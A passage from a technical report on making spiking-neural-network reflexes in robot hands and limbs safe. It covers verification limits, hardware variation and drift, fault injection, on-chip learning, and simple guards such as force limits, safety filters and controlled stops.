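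Other proofs deal with rhythms, which could be useful for walking. In *Rhythmic neuromorphic control of a pendulum*, Petri, Postoyan and Heemels (2025) analyse a controller that pushes a pendulum each time it passes its lowest point. They prove that the pendulum settles into the same steady swing from every starting state except hanging motionless. The proof simplifies the pendulum's equation for moderate angles and treats each push as instantaneous.

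### Are spiking networks harder to verify?

Seong and colleagues expect spiking networks to be harder to verify than ordinary ones because their inputs extend over time and their neurons switch abruptly between silence and firing. Complexity theory partly supports this. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that deciding whether any permitted input leads to a given output is NP-complete even for a network with one layer, so no known method solves every case quickly. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) shows that predicting the behaviour of a circuit of threshold neurons that contains loops is PSPACE-complete, which most researchers believe is harder still.

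According to the second paper, the extra difficulty comes mainly from the loops, which give the circuit a memory. An ordinary network with loops would be difficult for the same reason. If the number of time steps is fixed, engineers can unroll the network into a longer one without loops. A spiking network of 200 neurons running for 20 steps then becomes one with 4,000 yes-or-no decisions.

Small size and sparse activity make proof easier. The 320 time slots in the touch example allow about 10⁹⁶ patterns, but only about 5.5 million of them contain three pulses or fewer, and engineers could check a processor against every one of those. But a hard press, which matters most for safety, is likely to produce many more pulses.

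In practice, verification is well ahead for ordinary neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) compares five verification tools on 12 closed-loop problems. One tool, CORA, took 30 seconds to prove that a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables reaches its target height and stays there. The proof covers 50 control cycles, and the controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. CORA also took under four seconds to prove that an ordinary single-pendulum controller is safe over one second of movement. Gupta and colleagues, who took their controllers from earlier rounds of the same competition, could not show that the spiking version of a similar controller stays in range for even one cycle.

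These tools have limits too. CORA could neither prove nor disprove that a docking spacecraft, steered by a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, would keep to its speed limit for 40 seconds. It proved that another controller balances a pole on a cart, but only after shrinking each range of starting states to 40% of its original size.

According to *Vancomycert* (2026), closed-loop tools of this kind can cover only a limited time, because their approximation errors build up from step to step. To cover unlimited time, engineers can look for a barrier certificate, which proves that the system never crosses from safe states into unsafe ones. They can also prove that a set of commands is safe and then show that the network always chooses from it.

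A reflex needs a shorter proof than the quadrotor did, because a response within 10 ms at 1 kHz takes only ten control cycles, a fifth as many. Training can also make a controller easier to verify. CORA took 423 seconds to verify a navigation controller with standard training, and two seconds to verify one trained to tolerate uncertainty in its inputs. Designers of spiking reflexes could probably speed up verification too by choosing a small network and training it for verification from the start.

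### What every proof takes for granted

A proof applies to a model, in which "force" means the modelled sensor's reading. If the real sensor has drifted and reports half the true force, a reflex proved to respond at 5 newtons will respond at 10. The model must also include a limit on how many false or missing pulses the sensor can produce. The network's weights must stay fixed unless the proof covers every change that on-chip learning could make.

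A proof also depends on the arithmetic it assumes. Suppose the original two-neuron reflex keeps fractions instead of rounding down, with the release neuron starting at 1 and the hold neuron at 3. The release neuron's potential then peaks at 3.5, 3.875, 3.969 and so on, approaching 4 without reaching it, so the neuron never fires. On a chip that rounds to two decimal places, the potential would reach 4.00 at the seventh step and the neuron would fire. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses this problem for ordinary neural controllers with safety guarantees that allow for finite precision. Whether a particular chip matches the model is a separate question.

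The limb model has to include the motor's delay and force limit. The stability proofs above leave these out because they treat each pulse as an instant change in the system's state. Friction, flexible joints and a changing load can also invalidate a proof based on a linear model.

Contact is the hardest part to model, because the forces change abruptly when a finger touches something. If the fingers keep closing at 0.1 metres per second for the 10 ms before the reflex cuts the torque, they travel 1 mm. This raises the force by 1 newton against soft foam with a stiffness of 1 newton per millimetre, but by 50 newtons against something as stiff as the body in the earlier collision example, at 50 newtons per millimetre. The theorem about the 10 ms response holds in both cases, so a proof that the hand is safe would also need a limit on closing speed and an assumption about the stiffest thing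 it might grip.

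## Does the chip in the limb behave like the design that was checked?

The chip in a robot's limb can behave differently from the design that was checked by proof or simulation, because no factory makes identical transistors, stored weights drift, and heat, age and radiation affect circuits. The size of the difference depends mainly on whether the chip computes digitally or with analog currents.

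### Digital, analogue and memory-based chips

A digital neuromorphic chip stores each neuron's voltage as a number, so two working copies with the same network can produce exactly the same pulses. Even a neuron that fires partly at random can be repeatable. *An Open-Source LFSR-Based Stochastic Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neuron in SkyWater 130 nm* (2026) describes one that gets its random numbers from a shift register, a circuit that steps through a fixed sequence, so anyone who knows the starting value can replay the neuron's behaviour.

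An analogue neuron adds up currents on a capacitor. This can save energy, but the result depends on the individual transistors. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) describes two kinds of variation on a prototype of the BrainScaleS-2 chip. Manufacturing leaves permanent differences between circuits, which calibration can reduce. Heat, interference and unstable stored settings also make a circuit's response to the same input vary from trial to trial.

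Memory-based chips store their weights as resistances in memristors, such as the RRAM cells that dorsaVi is developing. These weights can change after programming even if nobody uses the chip.

IEEE Spectrum reports that developers using Innatera's Pulsar chip can load a network onto either its digital or its analogue cores. For a reflex that protects people, the digital cores seem the better choice unless they use too much energy.

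### What a 10% shift does to a grip

Suppose a single leaky neuron with a time constant τ of 2 ms decides when a hand lets go. A steady fingertip force of F newtons drives its voltage towards F/5, and the neuron fires on reaching its threshold θ, which is 1 in the design. Starting from rest, it fires after

t = τ ln[(F/5) / (F/5 − θ)]

If F/5 is no higher than θ, it never fires. A 10% error in θ has these effects:

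| Steady force | θ as designed | θ 10% too high | θ 10% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 newtons | Holds | Holds | Lets go after 5.5 ms |
| 5.2 newtons | Lets go after 6.5 ms | Holds | Lets go after 4.0 ms |
| 6.0 newtons | Lets go after 3.6 ms | Lets go after 5.0 ms | Lets go after 2.8 ms |

The hand now lets go at 5.5 or 4.5 newtons instead of 5. If the grip force is rising by 10 newtons a second, as in the cup example, the extra half newton delays the release by 50 ms. One badly set threshold can therefore leave a limb processor no faster than a central controller.

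Under the earlier theorems, the hand must let go above 5 newtons and hold on below 4. A designer who sets the release threshold at 4.5 newtons leaves a margin of 11% either way, which has to cover the combined effect of all the errors described below.

### Mismatch, heat and age

Device mismatch is the difference between circuits that are meant to be identical. *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware* (Mehta, AlKilany and colleagues, 2026) reports mismatch of up to 20% of the average value on DYNAP-SE, a research chip with 1,024 analogue neurons. If the release threshold were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of its mean, about 58% of uncalibrated hands would fall outside the 11% margin.

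Small voltage errors can have large effects because many analogue neurons run on tiny currents, which depend exponentially on voltage:

I ∝ e^(κV/U_T)

U_T is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, and κ is typically about 0.7. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (2026) uses a spread of 10 millivolts in its simulations, based on the specifications of a commercial transistor. In the formula, an offset of that size raises the current by 31%.

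Larger currents reduce the problem but use more power. *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025) simulated 200 copies of an analogue neuron. At the lowest currents, 20 to 25% failed to fire steadily, and firing rates varied by 36% among those that fired normally. With currents 1,000 times as large, every neuron fired and the variation fell to 11%.

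The same project measured a hardware neuron in a climate chamber. Its firing rate rose from about 0.5 pulses a second at 5 °C to 25 at 45 °C, or roughly 10% per degree. A robot hand that let go after a set number of pulses would let go too readily once warm, for instance from holding a hot pan. The experiment kept the control voltages fixed, and a circuit that adjusted them for temperature could remove part of the effect. Newer devices also respond to heat. *Monolithically Integrated VO2 Mott Oscillators for Energy-Efficient Spiking Neurons* (2026) reports a switching threshold that falls steadily as the temperature rises from 25 to 45 °C.

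Aging has a similar effect over months or years. Song, Hanamshet and colleagues (2021) explain in *Dynamic Reliability Management in Neuromorphic Computing* that the high voltages needed to operate memristors wear out the surrounding transistors, and that this wear becomes permanent if the transistors are used for too long without a break.

### Weights that drift

*Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) models the conductance G of a memory cell (the inverse of its resistance) as

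G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−0.005)

If t₀ is one second after programming, the conductance falls by 4% in the first hour, 5.5% in the first day and 8% in the first year. An 8% loss on every pressure input would move the release point from 4.5 to 4.9 newtons and use up most of the margin. *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA* (2025) also describes drift as large at first and then levelling off, generally at less than 20% of the intended value. It therefore makes sense to let a new chip settle before calibrating it.

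Conductance can also drift upward. *VeRA+* (2026) uses a model, checked against real devices, in which the average rise after a year is 1.5 microsiemens and the spread between cells is 1.1, with natural logarithms. Many chips store a weight as the difference between two cells, so the average rise cancels out but the random variation remains. This causes an error of about 8% in a weight of 20 microsiemens, or 2% when 16 such inputs act together. A neuron with many inputs is therefore safer than one that relies on a single cell.

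In *Fully Integrated Memristive Spiking Neural Network with Analog Neurons* (2025), imperfect neurons alone reduced gesture recognition accuracy by 3.19%, variation in the memory cells alone by 3.43%, and both together by 5.20%.

### Noise, rounding, bit flips and late pulses

Noise makes the release point vary from one reading to the next, rather than shifting it by a fixed amount. Suppose the processor compares the force with its threshold 1,000 times a second, with independent noise each time. A steady force three standard deviations of the noise below the threshold would trigger the reflex more than once a second on average. At five standard deviations below, it would do so about once an hour. Requiring several consecutive readings above the threshold makes these false releases rarer but delays every real release.

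Rounding is usually a smaller problem. An 8-bit converter that covers 0 to 20 newtons has steps of 0.08 newtons, so rounding moves the release point by at most 0.04 newtons. Radiation can do far more damage by flipping a stored bit. If a chip stores a weight of 40 as an 8-bit signed number, flipping the top bit turns it into −88, and pressing that sensor then makes the hand less likely to let go. Analogue circuits are more sensitive to their supply voltage. By the formula above, a 5-millivolt drop in a control voltage cuts the current by about 13%.

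Pulses can also arrive late, for example when many neurons share one connection. Suppose two pulses each add 0.55 to a neuron's voltage, so that together they reach 1.1 and the neuron fires. If one comes 1 ms late, the first contribution has decayed to 0.33, the total is 0.88, and the neuron does not fire. *Continuous signal sparse encoding using analog neuromorphic variability* (2025) tested a chip with random timing errors of this size and with missing pulses. Its method depends on differences between neurons, and making them more alike worsened the results. These differences can therefore be useful, but only if engineers fit the rest of the system to each chip.

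### Breaking the network on purpose

In fault injection, engineers insert faults deliberately and record what happens. *SpikeFI* (Spyrou, Hamdioui and Stratigopoulos, 2024) did this in software with two spiking networks, one for handwritten digits and one for hand gestures. It ran 189,956 rounds in about three and a half days. Some faults silenced a neuron or made it fire constantly, while others changed its threshold, its timing or a single weight.

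In the first two layers of the digit network, no silent or constantly firing neuron had any effect, and in the third only 2% did. The output layer was much more fragile. A single constantly firing output neuron cut accuracy from 97.8% to about 10%, while a silent one lowered it by about 10 percentage points. The digit network tolerated thresholds between roughly 40% and 200% of the design value, but the gesture network lost accuracy after small changes, so one network's resilience is weak evidence about another's.

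A reflex may have only one or two output neurons, so it resembles the fragile end of these networks. The ranking of faults can also change with what the hand is doing. If a finger is trapped, the dangerous fault is a release neuron that never fires, but if the hand is holding hot oil, it is one that fires constantly and makes the hand let go.

Faults outside the neurons can also change how the chip behaves. *Reliability Analysis of a Spiking Neural Network Hardware Accelerator* describes injecting such faults into a reconfigurable chip to find the parts that need protection. Spyrou, Stratigopoulos and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the Trustworthiness of Spiking Neural Networks and Neuromorphic Systems* that an error in the memory that routes pulses can produce a completely different network.

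Borderline inputs are the best at exposing faults. *Compact Functional Testing for Neuromorphic Computing Circuits* ranks inputs by the difference in pulse count between the network's top two answers. About ten inputs with small differences exposed nearly all the faults that affected accuracy, and the method also worked on real hardware. For the hand, this means testing with forces just above and below the release threshold. A press of 10 newtons would open the hand even if the threshold were 50% too high, so it would not reveal that fault.

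Engineers can also use software to design the test input. *Minimum Time Maximum Fault Coverage Testing of Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2024) describes a method that cuts the test from minutes to seconds with near-perfect fault coverage, making it short enough to repeat while the robot is idle.

### Why one good unit says little about the next

A type test examines one or a few units to represent a whole product line. This works well for digital chips with identical software, although it cannot catch a manufacturing defect in a later unit. It works less well for analogue chips. *An Energy-Efficient Adiabatic Capacitive Neural Network Chip* (2025) compared five copies of an analogue chip that does not use pulses. Repeated runs on one chip varied by less than 0.14%, but the chips' average error against the original software ranged from 0.84% to 2.18%. All five matched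 the software on every run for 90.3% of the inputs.

Under the zero-failure rule, about 300 randomly chosen units must be tested without a fault to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of units are faulty. Simulating chips is cheaper than testing them. *Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) simulated a controller with 200 random sets of circuit variations and found that it kept tracking its target. Even if all 200 runs succeeded, the same rule would still allow a failure rate of up to 1.5% in real chips, and the rate could be higher if the simulation underestimated the variation.

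Calibration means measuring each chip and adjusting it. In *1024-Channel 0.8V 23.9-nW/Channel Event-based Compute In-memory Neural Spike Detector* (2025), two adjustment bits per channel cut the share of channels with an accuracy below 0.8 from 20.76% to 7.42%. At that rate, a skin with 1,000 such channels would still have about 74 below 0.8. *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations* (2023) notes that individual BrainScaleS-2 chips still behave differently after calibration. The measuring circuits also vary. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (2023) describes the calibration of an earlier BrainScaleS system, where engineers had to account for a different readout offset at each neuron.

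Another approach is to train the network on the chip itself. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the learned weights then compensate for the chip's fixed errors. But each robot then has its own network, so a type test can cover only the training procedure, and every unit needs a final test.

Periodic self-tests catch faults that appear later. One design in Spyrou and colleagues' 2025 overview counts a neuron's output pulses and raises an error if there are too many without input. The chip can then switch the neuron off, and a network trained to cope with missing neurons loses little accuracy. A reflex with only one release neuron could not release if that neuron were switched off, so it needs a spare. *On-Line Testing of Neuromorphic Hardware* uses two small classifiers to estimate whether each answer is likely to be right, and replays the input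 if confidence is low. Most answers come without delay, but a borderline press might need a replay when the reflex has little time for one.

A self-test of the chip alone also misses a worn sensor. A better routine would press each fingertip against a spring of known stiffness and check the force at which the hand lets go.

### When the processor changes itself

On-chip learning makes deliberate use of some of these gradual shifts. John, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics*, built a skin that makes a robot arm pull away from pain. About 50 weak electrical pulses, representing harmless touches, never reached the skin's pain threshold. After one strong pulse, representing an injury, the same weak pulses reached it within 20 pulses. The skin also learned to associate the texture of a sharp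 pencil tip with pain after three repetitions, and then reacted to the texture without any pain signal. This is useful if a pain sensor breaks, but the skin might also learn to treat a harmless handle as painful if touching it coincided with pain three times.

Learning can also make a reflex too tolerant. Suppose a hand raises its release point by 1% after each needless release, so that it drops fewer things. Starting from 4.5 newtons, it passes the 5-newton limit after 11 needless releases and reaches 9 newtons after 70. None of those contacts did any harm and each adjustment was sensible, but the hand would now squeeze a trapped finger twice as hard before letting go. The earlier tests and proofs were for a hand that lets go at 4.5 newtons, so they no longer apply.

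Still, letting a processor learn can help it compensate for wear and poor hardware. If wear makes the skin report forces 10% too low, a processor that doesn't learn and is set to let go at 4.5 newtons will let go at 5. In simulations, *A feedback control optimizer for online and hardware-aware training* (2026) restored full accuracy despite strong mismatch by using two neurons in place of one. *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) then ran the method on the DYNAP-SE chip. In *SpikeFI*, the digit network trained successfully despite as many as 100 faults.

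In *STDP-Trained Spiking Neural Network Reliability Assessment Through Fault Injections* (Jouni and Stratigopoulos, 2025), a network that learns from the timing of its own pulses adapted to some faults but needed extra protection against others. Learning also takes far too many attempts for a reflex that should work the first time the limb traps someone's finger. *Training slow silicon neurons to control extremely fast robots* (2026) used 2,000 attempts per training run.

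The simplest option is to let the chip learn in the factory, then freeze the network and test it. Calibration can continue afterwards because it returns the hand to a fixed release point, which further learning can move. The original evidence remains useful as long as each calibration ends with a check against a known force.

Another option is to bound the change. Mehta and colleagues adjusted their chip's gains (the strength of its connections) every 40 ms but kept them within a factor of 1.3 of the calibrated values. The adjustments raised accuracy from 71.4% to 88.6% on a task of distinguishing two spoken digits. The bound reflects the chip's operating range and was not meant as a safety limit. The same factor would let the hand's release point range from 3.5 to 5.9 newtons, so the hand would need a tighter bound.

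Bounding each weight separately is not enough either. Suppose a neuron receives 2.0 units of excitation and 1.0 of inhibition, a net drive of 1.0. If learning strengthens the excitation by 10% and weakens the inhibition by 10%, the net drive rises to 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3, an increase of 30%. Engineers would have to bound the release point itself, or prove that the reflex works for every permitted combination of weights.

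Retesting after each change gives limited assurance. A self-test usually compares the chip's answers with stored ones from the old network, so it cannot distinguish a useful change from a fault. The correct answers would have to come from the specification instead. The 3,000 trapped-finger trials described earlier take more than eight hours on a rig, which might be acceptable after a yearly update but not after every shift. Frequent learning also wears out memristors. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* gives their expected lifetime as between a million and a billion updates, which is 12 days to 32 years at one update a second.

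For a reflex that protects people, it seems best to confine learning to the layers above it. A learning controller could choose a gentler grip, slow the hand near people or select one of a few release points that engineers have already tested. The reflex itself will then not improve with experience, which matters little for a hand that must open when it traps a finger, but more for one that has to hold many different objects without dropping them.

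## Can a simple guard make an unproved reflex acceptable?

Engineers who cannot prove what a reflex network will command can still limit what its commands do to the limb. They put a guard between the network and the motor. The guard is a separate, much simpler mechanism that limits or cuts the motor's effort, and engineers verify it instead of the network. A useful guarantee would be that the fingers never press with more than 20 newtons, whatever the limb processor commands. Such a guarantee holds for any network, even one that drifts or keeps learning, because it does not depend on what the network computes.

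The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes practical robots that pair learned policies with fixed speed and force limits. It also cites a training method that reduced a policy's safety violations by 83.6%, but this kind of training doesn't set a maximum on violations.

Guards handle wrong movements better than missing ones. If the robot's hand traps someone's finger and the network fails to open the hand, a force limit caps the squeeze but does not free the finger. A guard that opened the hand would be a second reflex, and engineers would have to verify it too.

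### From springs to cut-off switches

The simplest guard is a soft pad or a spring between the motor and the limb. It needs no sensor and has no delay. In the earlier collision example, a cover that made the contact a quarter as stiff halved the peak force. But a pad does not limit the force of a slow squeeze, because the motor compresses the pad and then pushes through it at full force.

A current limit caps how hard a limb can squeeze, since a motor's torque is roughly proportional to its current. If an arm pushes with 10 newtons per amp, a 20-amp limit in the motor drive holds it to 200 newtons. However, even a weak push makes a limb move fast if it lasts long enough. A force of 20 newtons brings a 4 kg arm to 0.5 metres per second in 100 ms, so the arm also needs a speed limit, enforced by comparing its measured speed with a maximum.

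When a limit trips, the guard often uses safe torque off, which removes the power the motor needs to produce torque. The signal for it can bypass the limb processor. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency stop that cuts the power with two monitored switches. From component data, Siemens calculated 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour for the whole chain, more than 100 times below the 10⁻⁶ limit discussed earlier. This stop does not need 3 million hours of testing, because its parts are simple and their failure rates are known. However, safe torque off does not brake the limb, so it coasts, or falls under its own weight unless it has a mechanical brake.

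A watchdog is a timer that cuts the torque unless the limb processor resets it regularly, for example every 2 ms. It detects a crashed processor or a broken cable, but not a network that resets the timer on schedule while commanding the wrong movement.

### What a wrong command can do in 5 ms

Suppose the 4 kg arm is moving at 0.25 metres per second when the network wrongly commands the full 200 newtons forwards. The guard takes 5 ms to detect this and cut the torque. In that time the arm gains

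Δv = F t / m = 200 × 0.005 / 4 = 0.25 m/s

It now moves at 0.5 metres per second, with four times the kinetic energy: 0.5 joules instead of 0.125.

Whether that is too much depends on what the arm hits. The usual reference is ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work next to people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard, ISO 10218-2, incorporated this specification, including its force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) traces these limits partly to a University of Mainz study that measured when slowly applied pressure began to hurt 100 healthy adults. For impacts shorter than half a second, the permitted force is at least twice as high.

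Zanella and colleagues also show how a force limit becomes a speed limit. They treat flesh as a spring of stiffness k between two masses, the robot's effective mass m_R and the body part's m_H. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed and both masses move at the same speed. By then the spring has absorbed the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost, which must not exceed what it stores at the permitted force F_max:

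½ × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) × v² ≤ F_max² / 2k

If the body part is against a table and cannot recoil, m_H is effectively infinite, and the flesh absorbs the robot's full kinetic energy, ½ m_R v². The specification gives a forearm, for example, an effective mass of 2 kg and an energy limit of 1.3 joules. Within that limit, the 4 kg arm could hit a free forearm at up to 1.4 metres per second, but a trapped one at only 0.8 metres per second.

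For a hand and a blunt robot, the limit is 0.49 joules, according to Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*. If the hand is trapped, the arm may hit it at no more than √(2 × 0.49 / 4) ≈ 0.495 metres per second. The wrong command took the arm just past this. To prevent that, engineers have to leave room for whatever speed the arm can gain before the guard acts:

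v + F t / m ≤ 0.495 m/s

They can meet this condition by limiting the normal speed v or the motor force F:

| Guard cuts the torque after | Permitted speed with a 200-newton motor | Permitted motor force at 0.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 0.44 m/s | 380 newtons |
| 5 ms | 0.24 m/s | 76 newtons |
| 10 ms | None | 38 newtons |

With a 10 ms guard and the full 200 newtons, no speed is safe, because a wrong command could take the arm past the limit even from a standstill. A weaker motor would help, but it would also take longer to stop the arm. Another option is to cap the force only in the direction of travel. The arm could then speed up with 76 newtons and still brake with 200, provided the guard has a reliable measurement of the arm's direction.

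### What the contact limits leave out

The 0.49 joule limit applies to blunt surfaces. For an edge that traps a hand, Thumm and colleagues use 0.02 joules, a figure from a study of skin damage. The 4 kg arm could then move at only 0.1 metres per second, and with a 5 ms guard its motor force would have to stay below 80 newtons even if it started from rest. The survey of robot hands reports a similar effect on the human upper arm, where the impact threshold was about 272 newtons for a cylinder and 168 for a wedge. A robot therefore needs a lower speed limit while it is holding a screwdriver.

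The standard also has a reduced-speed mode, capped at 0.25 metres per second. Thumm and colleagues object that a heavy robot can exceed the force limits at this speed, and that even a light one can injure people if it has sharp parts. By the formula above, anything with an effective mass over about 16 kg would hit a trapped hand with more than 0.49 joules.

The specification estimates the effective mass as half the robot's moving mass plus the load. Zanella and colleagues point out that the true value changes with the robot's posture and the direction of impact, so the estimate makes some movements needlessly slow and others too fast.

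The survey found no standard for the pinching and crushing hazards of hands with several fingers, which is the largest gap for limb processors in hands. It also describes most of the ISO/TS 15066 limits as preliminary. These limits concern contact with the robot, so a hand can meet all of them and still drop a pan of hot oil.

### Guards that act before the limit

A guard that waits until the arm is too fast or too close always acts late. The Simplex architecture avoids this by looking ahead. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers devised it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified one, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller only has to keep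 the system safe or bring it back to safety, not do the capable controller's job.

Suppose the 4 kg arm approaches a table at 0.5 metres per second, and the simple controller only brakes, with a force of 200 newtons. Braking from this speed takes 2.5 mm. But if the monitor needs 5 ms to switch, a wrong command during that time could move the arm 3.1 mm and speed it up to 0.75 metres per second. Stopping would then take another 5.6 mm, so the monitor has to start switching when the gap shrinks to about 9 mm. The proof depends only on the arm's mass, the motor's force and the switching delay, not on the network.

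The monitor can let the network run only in states from which engineers have proved the simple controller can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this set of states for mobile robots by giving the monitor several verified controllers to choose from (*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*). Their system stayed safe when they injected faults and when the unverified controller was a network trained by imitation.

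Thumm and colleagues apply a similar idea to robot arms. In every control cycle, their guard plans one more step of the intended movement followed by a complete stop. It then calculates everywhere the robot and a nearby person could be in that time, assuming the person moves no faster than 1.6 metres per second. If every possible contact stays within its energy limit, the robot takes the step. If not, it carries out the last stop that passed the check. The robot always has a checked stop available because it starts at rest and takes only steps that come with one.

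In simulations using people's recorded movements from 30 trials, a robot arm under this guard covered 92.6% of the path it would have covered unguarded. It covered 38.5% with a fixed speed limit of 0.25 metres per second instead, and 6.8% when it had to stop whenever someone came within 1.17 metres. The group had a real arm press against a force sensor 100 times, with different tools and simulated body parts, and no impact exceeded its limit. These tests used a standard pick-and-place movement, not a learned one, and the group gave the guard the body part's position. In use, the guarantee depends on a tracking system that locates people within a known error.

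A control barrier function adjusts the command instead of switching controllers. Engineers choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The guard then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γ h(x)

where γ is a positive constant. In words, the closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it, and at the boundary it may not go any further. The function h qualifies as a control barrier function if the robot always has at least one command that satisfies the inequality. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives a more general form, in which another increasing function of h can replace γh. As *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes, the guard picks the permitted command closest to the one that the controller asked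 for.

For a grip force F with a limit of 5 newtons, h can be 5 − F. With γ = 20 per second, the force may rise by at most 20 newtons a second when it is at 4 newtons, by 10 at 4.5, and not at all at 5. If the reflex commands a rise of 8 newtons a second at 4.5 newtons, the guard leaves the command unchanged. If someone pushes against the finger and the force reaches 6 newtons, the guard makes it fall by at least 20 newtons a second. Jäger and colleagues name chattering, or rapid switching back and forth, as a drawback of such filters.

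Filters of this kind now run on robots with learned controllers. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) added one to a pretrained policy without changing its weights, and used it to steer a small physical arm around a moving hazard. *VLPSA* (2026) reports fewer collisions in every case it tested. The filter helped with some tasks by preventing collisions that would have ended them, but it interfered with others. It was also limited when objects blocked the sensors' view.

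Results are much worse when the filter is a trained network too. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), collision rates were still 46 to 72% on two tasks when filters had to recognise hazards from camera images. Such a filter is not a simple guard, because it is a second network that also has to be verified. Guarding a limb processor is easier, because the guard can measure force, speed and current directly.

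### Shared sensors and false trips

A guard adds little if it fails in the same emergencies as the reflex. Suppose the reflex and the guard each fail in one in 1,000 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both fail in one in a million. But if a tenth of the reflex's failures come from a worn fingertip sensor that the guard also uses, both fail in about one in 10,000, or 100 times as often.

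The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) depends on the policy it guards. It uses the policy's attention (internal values that indicate which object the policy is about to handle) and stops treating that object as an obstacle. This saves computation, but if the policy targeted someone's hand by mistake, the filter might also stop treating the hand as an obstacle.

The guard needs its own sensor, preferably one that measures a different quantity. In a gripping hand, the guard could measure motor current while the reflex uses fingertip pressure. Current is a cruder measure of grip because friction in the gears distorts it, but wear on the fingertip skin does not affect it. The guard also needs its own chip and power supply. Ding and colleagues left their robot's onboard obstacle detector out of their safety argument partly because they had not established that it was independent.

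People may switch off a working guard if it trips falsely too often. With the five-standard-deviation margin from the earlier noise example, a guard would trip falsely about once an hour, which few factories would tolerate. Requiring two readings in a row before tripping cuts this to about one false trip in 3 million hours, if the noise in each reading is independent. Real noise often lasts longer than a millisecond, so the actual improvement would be smaller. The second reading also adds 1 ms of delay, during which the 4 kg arm can gain another 0.05 metres per second.

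It also helps if the guard slows the limb at a lower limit and cuts the torque only at a higher one, because most false alarms then cause a brief delay rather than a restart. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard requires checksums and protection against unauthorised changes for safety settings, which makes it harder to raise a troublesome limit unnoticed.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

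Cutting the torque is safe only if a limb without power is harmless. If a hand holding the pan of hot oil loses power, its fingers may go slack and drop the pan, or its gears may lock and trap a person's finger against the handle. Manufacturers already make exceptions for such cases. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button*, a page from a robot manual, describes a stop that halts the drive motors but maintains their torque so that the robot does not slide down a slope.

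A better guard for the hand might limit the current instead of cutting the power. Capping the grip at 20 newtons would still let the hand hold the pan, which needs 15, and no reflex could squeeze a trapped finger harder than the cap. The limit would not prevent a reflex from wrongly opening the hand. A minimum grip force would prevent that, but it would also keep a trapped finger clamped. If the load is dangerous, the robot needs a controlled stop in which it puts the pan down before letting go. An arm that merely stops can also leave a person pinned, so in the clamping tests by Thumm and colleagues, a separate reaction relieved the pressure within 100 ms.

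Balancing robots are even harder to protect with a simple guard. Synapticon, a motor-drive maker, warns in *HUMANOID ROBOTS EXPERT TALK* that safe torque off makes a humanoid fall uncontrollably. The usual alternative is a controlled stop, in which the robot stays powered and comes to a balanced standstill. ISO is drafting separate requirements for robots that could become unstable without power.

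Ding and colleagues tested an automatic stop on a Unitree G1 humanoid by interrupting its communications 12 times. Each time, a watchdog triggered the stop and the robot came to a stable stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. For a person stepping through a light barrier, they calculate a worst-case total stopping time of about 1.1 seconds. At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the person covers about 1.8 metres in that time, more than the 1.5-metre width of the robot's work area. Most of the delay is the robot's stopping movement. The stop also relies on the robot's balancing software, whose failure rate nobody has established.

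A robot can reach states from which a controlled stop is no longer possible. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to predict these states so that the robot can stop before it reaches one. On a real G1 humanoid, the network recognised 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail, but gave false alarms in 30% of the safe ones. In simulation, its strictest setting recognised 99.4% of the dangerous states, with false alarms in 38% of the safe ones. The paper is too generous in arguing that more than 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, a safety level for control systems, because the figure comes from simulation and the real robot did not reach it. Even in simulation, a floor with more friction than usual lowered the recognition of dangerous states from 88.8% to 74.7%.

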